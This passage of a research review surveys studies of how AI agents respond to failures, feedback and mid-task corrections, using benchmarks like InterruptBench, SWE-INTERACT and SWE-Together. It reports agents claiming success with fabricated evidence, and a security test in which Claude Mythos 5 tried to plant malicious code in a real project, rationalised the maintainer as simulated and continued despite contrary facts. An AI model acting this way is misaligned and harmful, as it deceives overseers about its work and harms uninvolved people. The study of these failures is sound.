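To find out why, Gumaan followed the same call with a failure message, a success message or a neutral acknowledgement. About 83% of the harm came from having the call in the context, and the message that it had failed made little difference. Models this small may copy text that larger ones would not, so the figures are weak evidence about current coding agents. But they show that a model can become more likely to repeat a failed action when the context contains both the action and accurate feedback about it.

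### What agents do when their tools report a failure

In an ordinary coding task, the history in the agent's context comes from its own work, and failed commands and tests signal when something is wrong. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, examined 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs by seven models on 89 command-line tasks. Two people checked each failed run, using a draft analysis by Claude Opus 4.6, and identified the error that decided the outcome and the point after which the agent never recovered.

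The deciding error came at a median of step 7, in runs that lasted a median of 27 steps. After the point of no return, the agents mostly did one of five things:

| What the agent mostly did | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Ran checks that couldn't change the result | 28% | 15% | 9 |
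| Claimed success using fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |
| Gave up | 18% | 4% | 2 |

Agents that repaired the wrong problem wasted the most steps, and they are the closest match to the agent in the shop. They could tell that something was wrong and kept trying to fix it, but misidentified the cause. They may have been attached to their diagnosis, or they may have had no better one. Lack of knowledge caused 24% of the deciding errors. Zhao and colleagues attribute only 4.1% to an agent carrying on despite evidence against its assumption, but that figure doesn't cover what the agent did after the deciding error.

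Sometimes the tools don't report a problem in time. In one run, GPT-5 tried to switch to a project's folder, and the command failed without an error message. The agent then built an entire website in the wrong place and got no feedback about the mistake until step 23, when it tried to save the work to the project's history.

About the same share of successful and failed runs received an error signal (74% and 72%), but 92% of successful runs responded to at least one signal before the point of no return, compared with 37% of failed ones. Part of this gap may come from how the researchers measured it. They placed the point of no return with hindsight, and in failed runs it came a median of one step after the deciding error, which left little time for a response to count. Agents often change course successfully, and 71% of the successful runs had recovered from at least one error.

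Agents sometimes simply repeat their mistakes in games with hidden rules. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe one such game in *ODYSSEYARENA*, where an agent has to turn on a set of lights, but each light responds only when certain others are on or off. They examined 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview across their games. The agent repeated invalid actions despite explicit negative feedback in 13 runs, failed to explore in 38, and failed to use information it had already gathered in 27. Some runs had more than one of these problems.

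When the researchers told Gemini the rules, its success rate in the lights game rose from 44% to 100%. That suggests the agent repeated itself because it didn't know what else to try, although an agent that knows the rules is also less likely to start on a bad plan. The set-up may also have encouraged repetition, because it kept the agent's past actions and their results but removed its earlier reasoning.

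*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on questions that required research. In 68 of the runs (72%), evidence contradicting the mistake appeared before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7 runs. In 41 they had it in their context but never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on. For example, one agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported that it had verified the gyms.

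Something flagged a problem in 29 runs, and agents responded to a problem in 34, usually by retrying or making a new plan. No response fully removed the mistake, and only four removed part of it. New plans typically changed the next action but kept the belief behind it, so the same problem came back in another form.

The study can't show that detecting a mistake never helps, because it includes only failed runs. If a team had spotted and removed its mistake, the run would probably have succeeded and stayed out of the sample. Some teams also lost the chance to recover. In 55% of the 29 runs by one system, Magentic-One, the surrounding software produced a final answer that no agent had written, typically after a content filter stopped the run. Claude did all the annotation, and the only human check on its judgments was a comparison of where it located the errors with existing human labels.

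The 19 runs in which an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on are the most relevant to escalation, because the agent had not lost track of the evidence. But it may have misjudged what the evidence meant, or had no better plan. Only a comparison with a new copy of the agent could show whether the earlier work made the agent carry on.

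## Correct feedback on a single problem

Feedback in a long task often comes late or is hard to interpret. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how models respond to immediate, detailed feedback. The researchers gave models one question at a time, explained what was wrong with each incorrect answer and let them try again for up to ten rounds. The models corrected many mistakes but kept getting some questions wrong. The researchers attributed most of the remaining errors to feedback resistance, which means repeating an error after clear and accurate feedback about it.

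### Ten rounds of feedback

The questions came from existing tests. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, MMLU Pro covers many academic subjects and TriviaQA covers general knowledge. The models answering them (the solvers) included Claude 3.7, with and without extended thinking, and three of Meta's Llama models. Each question went through the same loop:

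1. The solver answers. If the answer is right, the loop ends.
2. If the answer is wrong, a critic writes feedback. The critic is a model that has the correct answer, all the solver's attempts and, where one exists, a worked solution. It has to explain which steps were wrong or how to reach the answer, without giving the answer away.
3. A filter removes the correct answer if the critic has mentioned it.
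4. The solver reads the question again, together with all its earlier attempts and the feedback on each, and gives a new answer.

The researchers compared three kinds of feedback: a fixed message telling the solver that it was wrong and should answer again, criticism from the solver's own model, and criticism from a separate model, GPT-4.1 mini. The Llama models did worst with the fixed message and best with GPT-4.1 mini's feedback.

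For multiple-choice questions, the filter removes every way of writing the correct letter, and for trivia it removes every accepted name. For multiplication of five-digit numbers, it removes the partial products as well as the final answer, because a solver given the partial products would only have to add them up.

### How far the models fell short

Accuracy rose over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off. To judge how much better the models could have done, Jiang and colleagues estimated the accuracy they would have reached if they had used all the good feedback they received. This attainable level counts every case of feedback resistance as a problem the solver should have solved:

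attainable level = final accuracy + share of problems unsolved × share of those due to feedback resistance

Suppose a solver ends with 80 of 100 problems right, and 13 of the other 20 are cases of feedback resistance. Its attainable level is 93%, so it is 13 points short. On AIME, the two Claude models ended 15 to 25 points below their attainable level, or about five to seven of the 30 problems. On GPQA, they ended 3 to 8 points below it.

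OpenAI's o4-mini sorted the unsolved problems by cause. It attributed these shares to feedback resistance:

| Test | Claude 3.7 | Claude 3.7 with extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 100% |
| GPQA | 100% | 85.7% |
| TriviaQA | 72.4% | 71.7% |
| MMLU Pro | 64.6% | 62.8% |

Most of the other unsolved problems involved bad feedback, even though the critic had the answer. On one law question given to another solver, the critic repeatedly wrote that an insurer's duty to pay depended on the customer's premiums, but the correct argument was that it did not.

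The AIME result is weak evidence of resistance, even though it looks like the most serious failure. o4-mini attributed every unsolved AIME problem to resistance, so the attainable level is 100% and the gap is the share of problems that Claude failed to solve. Some of those problems may have been too hard for Claude even with good feedback. The instructions to o4-mini included a category for problems beyond the solver's knowledge, but the published results have only three categories and give no separate figure for it.

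Two people checked a sample of 50 errors from each test and agreed with o4-mini 96% of the time, which suggests it applied the categories as a person would. But a transcript in which a solver refuses to follow a correction can look much like one in which it tries and fails, and human readers have no better way than o4-mini to tell the two apart.

### Returning to a rejected answer

GPQA's smaller gap is better evidence that models fail to use feedback. Each question has four options, so a solver that never repeated a rejected answer would find the right one by its fourth attempt, even if it knew no science and used only the fact that its earlier answers were wrong. Unless it failed to give a readable answer, a solver that is still wrong after ten rounds must have repeated a rejected option, which lack of knowledge can't explain. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a solver could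 be wrong for ten rounds there without repeating an answer.

Such failures are few, though. The GPQA test has 198 questions, so a gap of 3 to 8 points is roughly 6 to 16 questions.

A solver might also return to a rejected answer because it has good reason to think the feedback is wrong. This may have happened in one of the paper's examples of resistance. Llama 4 Scout had to say which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, or Green Revolution, and chose wheat because of Norman Borlaug's work on high-yielding varieties. The critic replied that another cereal had come first but could not name it, and Scout chose wheat again. Scout's answer was reasonable, since histories of the Green Revolution usually begin with Borlaug's wheat in Mexico.

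The solver's prompt doesn't mention that the critic has the correct answer, so the solver has to guess how reliable the feedback is. A confident solver that assumes the critic is another fallible model could reasonably keep its answer for a round or two, but keeping it for ten rounds is harder to justify.

Bad questions probably don't explain most of the GPQA failures. Of the 29 GPQA questions that at least one of three Llama models failed to solve, all three failed on only two. If errors in the answer key caused most of the failures, the models should have failed on the same questions more often. The overlap was much larger on AIME, where all three failed on 5 of the 14 problems that at least one failed to solve. That may be because some of those problems were too hard for the models.

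### Saying yes and changing nothing

After giving feedback, Jiang and colleagues asked the solvers whether they understood it and whether they would update their view. The solvers answered yes to each question more than 95% of the time, including when they went on to make the same mistake.

For example, one problem was to find the probability that a random point in a rectangle is closer to the center than to any corner. The answer is ½. Each quarter of the rectangle has the center at one corner and a corner of the full rectangle diagonally opposite, and the line halfway between those two points cuts the quarter in half. Scout had assumed that the region near the center was a smaller rectangle with sides half as long, which gives ¼. The critic explained that the boundary was a slanting line. Scout said that its understanding had changed and repeated the explanation correctly, but then described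 a region with sides parallel to the rectangle's and answered ¼ again.

Scout could see the message and did not object to it, so it probably didn't forget the feedback or disagree with it. It may have been unable to turn a correct statement about the boundary into a new calculation, or it may have been biased toward its earlier solution.

### Forcing the solver to try something new

To test whether solvers get stuck because they repeat themselves, the researchers first raised the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, by 0.15 each round. The answers became more varied, but few of the new ones were right, so accuracy barely improved.

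They then combined the higher temperature with a rule against repetition. In each round, the solver produced 25 answers, and the software discarded any the solver had already tried and picked one of the rest at random. Accuracy improved considerably but still fell short of the attainable level. They tested this only on Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick because running the Claude models was too expensive.

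On multiple-choice questions, some improvement is almost guaranteed, because a solver that has ruled out one of four options and guesses among the other three has a one-in-three chance of being right. Those gains show that the solver had been wasting attempts, but not that it had started to use the explanation. The rule also fails when a solver is most stuck, because if all 25 answers are repeats, the software still has to pick one of them.

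### What predicts resistance

Jiang and colleagues looked for properties of a question or a model that would predict when feedback fails. The most promising was confidence. They had the solver answer each question 50 times, grouped the answers that agreed and calculated the semantic entropy, a measure of how much the answers vary:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the estimated probability of each distinct answer. If all 50 answers agree, H is 0. If they split evenly between two equally probable answers, H is about 0.69. The researchers compared this with how much the solver improved, relative to how much room it had to improve:

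improvement rate = (final accuracy − initial accuracy) / (1 − initial accuracy)

The rate was close to zero when entropy was low and reached 0.4 to 0.8 when entropy was high, so solvers with more consistent answers improved less. Jiang and colleagues conclude that confidence predicts resistance. But they describe generating the 50 answers after the solver has seen feedback. A solver that repeats its old answer 50 times after feedback will have zero entropy because it is resisting, so entropy partly measures the resistance it is supposed to predict.

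They also measured confidence before any feedback, which avoids the circularity, using the average probability that the solver gave to each piece of text in its first answer. This measure was a good predictor of whether the first answer was right but a poor predictor of how much the solver would improve. The evidence that confidence causes resistance is therefore mixed.

Other explanations did worse:

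- **Familiarity.** Models might cling to what they know about well-known subjects. The researchers used Wikipedia page views to measure how well known a subject was, and found no consistent relationship with how much Llama 3.3 improved.
- **Difficulty.** Scout started with 2.2% of five-digit multiplications right and 0.9% of six-digit ones, but improved more on the six-digit problems.

With good feedback, Llama 3.3's accuracy on five-digit multiplication problems rose from 5% to 73%. Eliminating wrong answers can't explain this gain, because there are far too many possible answers. The feedback included a step-by-step method for breaking the problem into smaller multiplications, which the model could follow.

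### What the experiment leaves open

Every retry includes all the solver's earlier attempts. The researchers didn't test a new copy of the solver with the feedback but without the failed answers, so the experiment can't show whether those answers hurt the solver's performance, as wrong attempts usually did with the reasoning models that Cheng and colleagues tested.

The researchers also didn't put another model's mistakes in the history, so the experiment can't show whether it matters that the failed answers are the solver's own.

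Another test is needed to tell resistance from inability. After Scout gives the wrong region a second time, an experimenter could start a new conversation and ask it to find the area of a region bounded by slanting lines. If Scout can't do that, being more willing to accept feedback wouldn't have helped. If it can, the problem is that it didn't connect what it knows to the correction.

The solvers also received criticism only when they were wrong, so the experiment can't show whether they would give way to mistaken criticism too.

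All these solvers are old, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to current agents. Jiang and colleagues thought training models to use feedback was the most promising remedy, but they lacked the computing power to try it.

### Showing a model where it went wrong

More recently, Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy (2026) varied the content of the feedback in *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction*. They asked Gemini 3 Flash Preview to write regular expressions, which are patterns that specify what text a program should accept. For each of 30 descriptions, a program tested the model's pattern on 12 pieces of text it should accept and 12 it should reject. The model had up to four attempts.

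In one condition, the feedback consisted of counterexamples: up to two pieces of text that the pattern had wrongly accepted and up to two that it had wrongly rejected. The pattern ".*", for instance, accepts any text, including none at all. If a model learns that it has wrongly accepted an empty piece of text, it can switch to ".+", which requires at least one character. The other conditions gave the model less to work with:

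| Feedback after a failed attempt | Tasks solved, out of 30 | Checks fixed for each one broken |
|---|---|---|
| None, with only one attempt allowed | 5 | — |
| The number of failed checks | 7 | 0.99 |
| A general request to correct the pattern | 8 | 0.67 |
| Counterexamples | 27 | 2.52 |

The model solved two more tasks than on its first attempt when told only how many checks had failed, and 22 more when given counterexamples.

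The last column helps explain the difference. With the less informative messages, the model broke at least as many checks as it fixed. It was changing its pattern in response to the messages, but its changes were little better than guesses. Someone who saw only that it had failed after three corrections might have thought it was ignoring them.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the weaker feedback. The reported averages imply that some of those runs ended before the model used all four attempts, leaving about 17 attempts unused in each of the two conditions. Even if every unused attempt had solved another task, the totals would have been 24 and 25, still below 27.

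A model given counterexamples can fix those cases without understanding the rule behind them. In a longer run with up to seven attempts, Gemini passed the original checks on all 30 tasks. The researchers then searched for further mistakes and let the model try to fix them. At the end, only 23 of the patterns had no known mistakes.

In the shop example, a developer who writes only that the diagnosis is wrong gives the agent feedback much like a count of failed checks. The agent learns that it should doubt plan A but not what to do instead. A counterexample would be a record of a customer being charged twice while the connection to the bank was fast. It would show that a slow connection can't be the whole explanation, and the agent could check any new diagnosis against it.

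### "Incorrect" in a smart home

Uninformative corrections also do little for agents that use tools. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang et al., 2025) tested agents in a simulated house. In one set of 50 tasks, the user hints at a problem, for example by saying that the living room feels sticky, and the agent must infer that it should turn on a dehumidifier. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 44% of these tasks. When a simulated user responded to failures with messages such as "Incorrect. Please review and try again", it completed five of the 28 tasks it had failed, which raised its success rate to 54%.

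Some of those failures were not really the agent's fault, because GPT-4.1 often set lights to change brightness gradually over two or three seconds and the simulator checked them immediately. When the researchers allowed a three-second delay in a separate analysis, success without any correction rose from 44% to 62%, so about nine of the 28 failures were due to timing. An agent told it was wrong in one of those cases could look at the light, find it at the right brightness and reasonably conclude there was nothing to fix.

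Seo and colleagues also studied tasks in which the agent schedules devices to run later. The scheduling tool confirms that it has saved the plan, but doesn't report whether the plan works. GPT-4.1 failed 85 of these tasks. The researchers tried two ways of helping it recover:

| Help given to the agent | Failures recovered, out of 85 |
|---|---|
| Regular prompts to review its schedule and check the house | 7 (8%) |
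| A message that the scheduled device was not in the expected state | 52 (61%) |

In both conditions, the agent could get the information it needed by inspecting the house. From the message, it also learned that something had gone wrong and roughly where to look. The message may have made the task easier too. The device should already have been running when the message arrived, so the agent could perhaps just switch it on instead of working out a schedule. That would explain why the agent recovered most often in the tasks with the most complicated timing, where it fixed 22 of 33 failures.

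### Stronger models make better use of feedback

If feedback often fails because a model can't act on it, more capable models should benefit more from the same feedback. The evidence mostly supports this. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) gave four models error messages and details of failed tests on 32 hard programming problems. All four improved, but the two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, kept improving from round to round, while GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V3 gained less.

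*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) had a large and a small model revise flawed responses, either with or without a user's feedback. The models got another try in both cases, so any difference comes from the feedback. On responses with naturally occurring flaws, feedback raised the share of issues resolved from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one.

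The small model gained more percentage points, but it also had more left to fix. By the improvement rate that Jiang and colleagues use, the large model did better:

large model: (0.89 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) ≈ 0.63

small model: (0.53 − 0.26) / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 0.36

Feedback closed almost two-thirds of the large model's remaining gap but only about a third of the small one's. The rates were closer, at 0.68 and 0.61, on responses the researchers had deliberately corrupted. A difference in ability explains these results more simply than a difference in resistance to correction, since the small model resolved far fewer issues even without feedback.

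## Corrections that arrive in the middle of a long task

An interruption is a user message that changes or corrects the task while the agent is still working. By then the agent has already edited files or filled in forms, and it has to work out how much of that to undo, whereas a model that gets feedback between attempts can start its next answer from scratch. Agents usually act on interruptions, but they often fail to combine the new information with what they have already done.

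### Changing the request partway through

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, introduced InterruptBench, which interrupts agents as they use websites. It has 165 tasks on five kinds of site, including a forum, a map and an online shop, and a program checks whether each task ends correctly. For every task, Claude Opus 4.5 turned the original request into a flawed opening request and a later message that repairs it. The message is one of three kinds:

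- An addition supplies a detail that the opening request left out.
- A revision corrects a detail that the opening request got wrong, such as a date or a product.
- A retraction drops a condition that the user no longer wants.

To time the message, the researchers first let the agent finish the opening request and counted its actions. They then replayed the first 60% of those actions, inserted the message and let the agent continue. If the first run took ten actions, the message arrived after the sixth. They judged both runs by the repaired request, so the run without the message shows how often an agent succeeds by luck. With additions, Claude Opus 4.5 had these results:

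| | Succeeds without the message | Fails without the message |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with the message | 21 | 70 |
| Fails with the message | 1 | 73 |

Opus completed 91 tasks with the message and 22 without it. The same sums for all six models give these success rates, with the rate without the message in brackets:

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
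| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
| Qwen3 | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

Revision is the closest match to a correction, and an agent that ignores one almost always fails. Opus passed 50% within about 15 actions of the message, and most models made nearly all their gains within ten. (The paper's appendix labels two of the outcomes for revisions and retractions the wrong way round. Read literally, it would mean that corrections made Opus fail 86 tasks it would otherwise have completed, which contradicts the paper's own graphs.)

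However, the user is correcting their own mistake. The agent has done what the user asked, so it has no diagnosis of its own to defend. It also has no grounds to disagree, since users know best which product they want. In the shop example, the developer and the agent disagree about a fact, and either of them could be wrong.

### Hard tasks or ignored messages

Opus still failed almost half of the tasks after receiving a message containing everything it needed. Zou and colleagues didn't test the models with the complete request from the start, which would have shown how many of those tasks were too hard.

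The table indirectly suggests that most of the failures came from the difficulty of the tasks. All three versions of a task have the same goal, so agents that kept following the opening request should do worse when it is wrong than when it is only incomplete. Opus completed 91 tasks after an addition, 89 after a revision and 85 after a retraction, and the kind of message made little difference to the other models either. The choice of model mattered far more. Agents could also have overlooked messages at the same rate whatever the messages said, which this comparison would not reveal, so it would still be useful to test them with the complete request from the start.

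The agents also wrote more when they received an addition, even in tasks that they failed both with and without it. In those tasks, Haiku wrote an extra 2,624 tokens (short pieces of text) per run, although it took only about one more action. Sonnet wrote 1,128 more and Opus 351 more. So the agents probably noticed the message, but we can't tell from the extra text whether they were using it or finding reasons to dismiss it.

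Some failures came from following only part of a message. In one task, the agent was comparing walking and driving times from downtown Pittsburgh to Carnegie Mellon University when the user asked it to start from Randyland, also in the city. In the failed run, the old starting point stayed in the map's "From" field, so the agent reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, the agent changed the field and recalculated the route.

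After a correction, an agent's old plan can remain in the website or code it has been changing, as well as in its memory and notes. For example, an agent that accepts the developer's diagnosis still has to find and undo its edits to the payment code.

### Several messages, and later ones

Zou and colleagues also wrote opening requests with several flaws and corrected the flaws over three messages. Opus's success rate rose from 5% with no messages to 21% after one, 36% after two and 42% after three. Much of this rise is unavoidable, because after one message the request still has other flaws.

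A more informative comparison is between three messages that each give part of the correction and one message that gives all of it. Opus scored 42% with three messages and between 52% and 55% with one, so splitting the correction seems to have hurt its performance. Haiku and Sonnet did about equally well either way. The researchers also report that DeepSeek got worse after the third message, which they attribute to the model combining updates poorly, but the drop was only one task.

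Opus succeeded in 47% of tasks when the message came a fifth of the way through and 57% when it came four-fifths of the way through. This is rough evidence against escalation, because if completed work made Opus less willing to change course, later messages should have lowered its success rate.

The researchers conclude that smaller models do worse when messages arrive later, but the evidence is poor. Haiku and DeepSeek have identical figures on every website from the 40% point onwards. Haiku's listed success rate at the 60% point is 28%, but it scored 37% or 38% in the main results, so someone probably copied DeepSeek's figures into Haiku's rows. Mistral and Qwen also have identical figures at the 80% point. Sonnet, Qwen and DeepSeek did decline, but only by about four to six points, which could easily be chance with 165 tasks.

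### A simulated developer who reviews the code

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal et al., 2026) tested agents on two versions of each of 75 programming tasks from existing benchmarks. In one version, the agent received all the requirements at the start. In the other, it had to get them from a language model playing a developer.

The simulated developer opens with a vague request and approves almost any reasonable plan. Once the agent has written some code, the developer inspects it and raises one problem at a time until the agent has heard every requirement. The researchers modeled this behavior on *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, which *SWE-DIVE* (2026), a newer benchmark, also uses for its simulated users. The original tests then decide whether the final code is correct:

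| Model | All requirements at the start | Requirements from the simulated developer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51% | 27% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29% | 17% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21% | 19% |

The two best models solved only about half as many tasks with the simulated developer. The researchers' other results suggest that poor responses to correction did not cause this drop.

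They also tried a neutral user who gives the agent requirements when asked and makes far fewer corrections. Opus 4.8 solved 29% of tasks with the neutral user and 23% with the demanding developer when the same model played both users. GPT-5.5 solved 29% with the neutral user and 25% with the developer. So most of the drop from around 50% occurred even with a user who rarely objected. One possible reason is that a simulated user can leave out or reword details that the tests check. In one task, the tests called a function in a way the user had never mentioned.

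More feedback sometimes went with better results. GPT-5.5 reviewed work more thoroughly than Opus 4.7 when playing the developer. With GPT-5.5 as the developer, the agent Opus 4.8 exchanged messages with it about 12 times per task instead of 7 and solved 31% of tasks instead of 23%. Raghavendra and colleagues attribute improvements like this to the agent receiving the full requirements by the end.

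By the end of the task, code from Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 addressed more than 90% of the stated goals on average, according to another model that graded it. These agents generally did what the developer asked, but not accurately enough to pass the tests. Kimi's problem was that it usually submitted its work after the first correction, before the developer could raise anything else.

GPT-5.5 then labeled the causes of failure in 287 failed runs, and could give a run more than one label. Technical bugs and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels, misunderstandings 14%, and requirements the user never mentioned 12%. The rest were for new work that broke something that had been correct.

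The researchers define "forgotten" broadly, as ignoring an earlier requirement and never implementing it. An agent could do this because it lost track of the requirement or because it stuck with a different design. Their example looks more like losing track. The user first asked the program to notify components when it canceled them, and later asked for a way to promote one component over another. The agent built the promotion feature but left out the notification for the component that lost its place.

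The simulated developer's complaints can also make an agent look more careless than it is. In one session, the developer approved a plan and then called a set of options "wrong", although the exact options had not come up before. A correction like this is new information, and the agent loses little by accepting it.

### Replaying real coding sessions

In *SWE-INTERACT*, the researchers decided how the developer should behave. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead bases each simulated user on a real person. Its 109 tasks come from a search of 11,260 recorded coding sessions for work the researchers could reproduce and test. Each simulated user has a record of what the original user wanted and what prompted them to speak. After each of the agent's turns, the simulated user either stays silent or sends a message, for example to redirect the agent or add a requirement.

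Another model scores the final code against a fixed list of goals, and a score of at least 0.85 counts as a pass. The benchmark also measures how much correcting the agent needed:

user correction = number of explicit corrections + 0.2 × number of hints

| Model | Runs passed | User correction per run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 1.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 1.59 |
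| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 1.53 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 1.76 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 2.17 |

For comparison, on the tasks where the researchers could recover the code from the original sessions, that code passed about 78% of the time. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so current agents may do better.

Models that passed more often generally needed fewer corrections, with a correlation of −0.92. But the number of corrections doesn't measure how well a model responds to them. Suppose one agent makes three mistakes and fixes each as soon as the user points it out, while another makes one mistake and ignores the user's correction. The first agent needed three corrections and the second received only one, so the second looks better even though it failed to update. To measure updating, the benchmark would need to report how often a correction led to a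 fix.

In *SWE-Together*, the user can correct the agent only after it has finished a turn, so the benchmark can't show how an agent would respond if the shop's developer sent a correction at step 40 of a 60-step repair.

The simulated users seem fairly realistic. When four people compared pairs of sessions and tried to identify the one with the real user, they chose the simulated one 46% of the time, which is close to chance. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) compared several simulators with recorded users and found that the one from *SWE-Together* did about equally well in short and long sessions, whereas the one from *SWE-INTERACT* scored highest in the shortest. *SWE-WhatIf* suggests that this is because *SWE-Together* gives its simulator everything the real user went on to write. One error that *SWE-WhatIf* checks for is a simulator letting the agent keep working where the real user stepped in to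 correct it. This error makes the task easier or harder for reasons unrelated to the agent. *UserSWE* (2026) also warns that the choice of simulated personality can substantially change a model's score.

### Early guesses that outlast later information

An agent can also go wrong by answering before it has all the information. Laban and Hayashi (2025) studied this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting complete instructions into pieces and having a simulated user reveal at most one per message. In one problem, the user asks how long Jay will need to prepare for a snowball fight. Later messages explain that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, he wants 60, and 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before it learns about the melting will probably say 60 / 20 = 3 hours. Since 8 snowballs melt every hour, the right answer is 60 / (20 − 8) = 5 hours.

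The researchers tested 15 models on 600 instructions, including requests for code, database queries and summaries. Every model did worse on every kind of task when the information came in pieces over several messages, and scores fell by 39% on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on database queries fell from 97 to 44. Models kept 95% of their original performance when they received the same pieces as a list in one message, so the wording of the pieces wasn't the problem. In a smaller test with two models, splitting the instruction into just two messages was enough to cause a decline.

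Laban and Hayashi found that models often proposed a complete answer too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on that answer when new information arrived. The models' best runs were only 16% worse than with complete instructions, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. This is consistent with models struggling to recover from wrong early guesses, while guesses that happen to be right do no harm.

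Two further tests help separate losing track of information from being misled by the earlier conversation. In one, the user restated everything in a final message. In the other, every message repeated all the information so far. The average scores on four kinds of task were:

| How the model received the information | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| As a list in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
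| In pieces, with everything restated at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| In pieces, with each message repeating the earlier ones | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| In pieces, with no repetition | 59.1 | 50.4 |

For GPT-4o, the total loss divides as follows:

90.9 − 59.1 = (90.9 − 76.6) + (76.6 − 59.1)

31.8 = 14.3 + 17.5

Restating everything recovered 17.5 points, partly by bringing the information together and partly by giving the model another attempt. The other 14.3 points remained lost even though the last message contained everything the model needed. A model given the same list without the earlier conversation did much better, so something in that conversation lowered GPT-4o's performance.

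This resembles the comparison between an agent with 40 steps of failed work and a new copy without them. It doesn't establish that the model was defending its own answer, because Laban and Hayashi didn't replace the early answers with another model's or with unrelated text. Cheng and colleagues found that wrong attempts mislead models even when a different model wrote them.

The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. These models are now old. *SWE-INTERACT* found a similar decline in models from 2026, but the two studies aren't directly comparable, because its agents wrote whole features over many steps and its simulated developer sometimes left out requirements.

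### Facts that change the answer but not the action

In these benchmarks, the worst result of ignoring a message is a failed task. The stakes were higher in July 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project during a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The model described the project's maintainer, who had no connection to the test, as part of the exercise. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

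*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) replayed the incident in a simulation to test whether better information would have stopped the model. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even after the researchers added 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person or that the model was on the real internet.

The researchers wrote these facts into the summary of earlier work from which the model continued, just before the harmful step, rather than sending them in a message. To the model, it would have looked as if it had learned them earlier and carried on working. The experiment therefore tests whether a model acts on information in its context, and a warning from a person might have had more effect.

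The model had not simply overlooked the facts. When the researchers gave it the same summary and asked directly about the maintainer, about four additions were enough that, more than half the time, it answered that an attack would harm a real person and was off limits. Several other models also continued where they said an attack would do harm. Similarly, Llama 4 Scout could explain what was wrong with its geometry and then repeat the mistake.

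An explicit ban worked much better. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling Mythos 5 not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs (12%). With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 4% to 30%, which is still far too high for an action this harmful. The difference suggests that telling an agent what to stop doing is safer than giving it the facts and expecting it to conclude that it should stop.

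Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning, reaching the conclusion that allowed it to finish its task. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found favored continuing. Mythos 5 also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as it got further into the task, without evidence to justify the change.

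That last result is consistent with earlier work distorting the model's judgment, but Mythos 5 might have been just as willing to attack at the start of the task. The researchers also ran 100 other simulated scenarios. In these, Mythos 5 attempted an attack 60% of the time and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 never did, though Opus 5.5 was also more likely to recognize that it was being tested. Each scenario began with a summary of failed attempts, so the researchers had no comparison with an agent that had not failed yet.

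## Corrections in real use, and whether they last

In benchmarks and replays, researchers decide what the user objects to and when. In real coding sessions, people often object to agents' work, but the records rarely show whether the agent then changed its behavior.

### How often people push back

By September 2026, *SWE-chat*, which supplied sessions for *SWE-Together* and *SWE-INTERACT*, held almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 user prompts. In 50.2% of prompts to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users interrupted the agent or pushed back on its work. They halted it partway through a turn in 4.5% of prompts and pushed back after it had finished its turn in the other 45.7%. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns.

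The researchers divide pushback into three kinds:

- In a correction, the user supplies missing information or redirects the agent. One user pointed out that the agent had overlooked an available field in an API, the interface through which one program requests data from another.
- In a rejection, the user refuses or undoes the work. One user reverted changes that the agent had already committed and asked for a completely different approach.
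- In a failure report, the user says that the result doesn't work. One agent announced a successful fix, and the user replied with a screenshot of the feature still failing.

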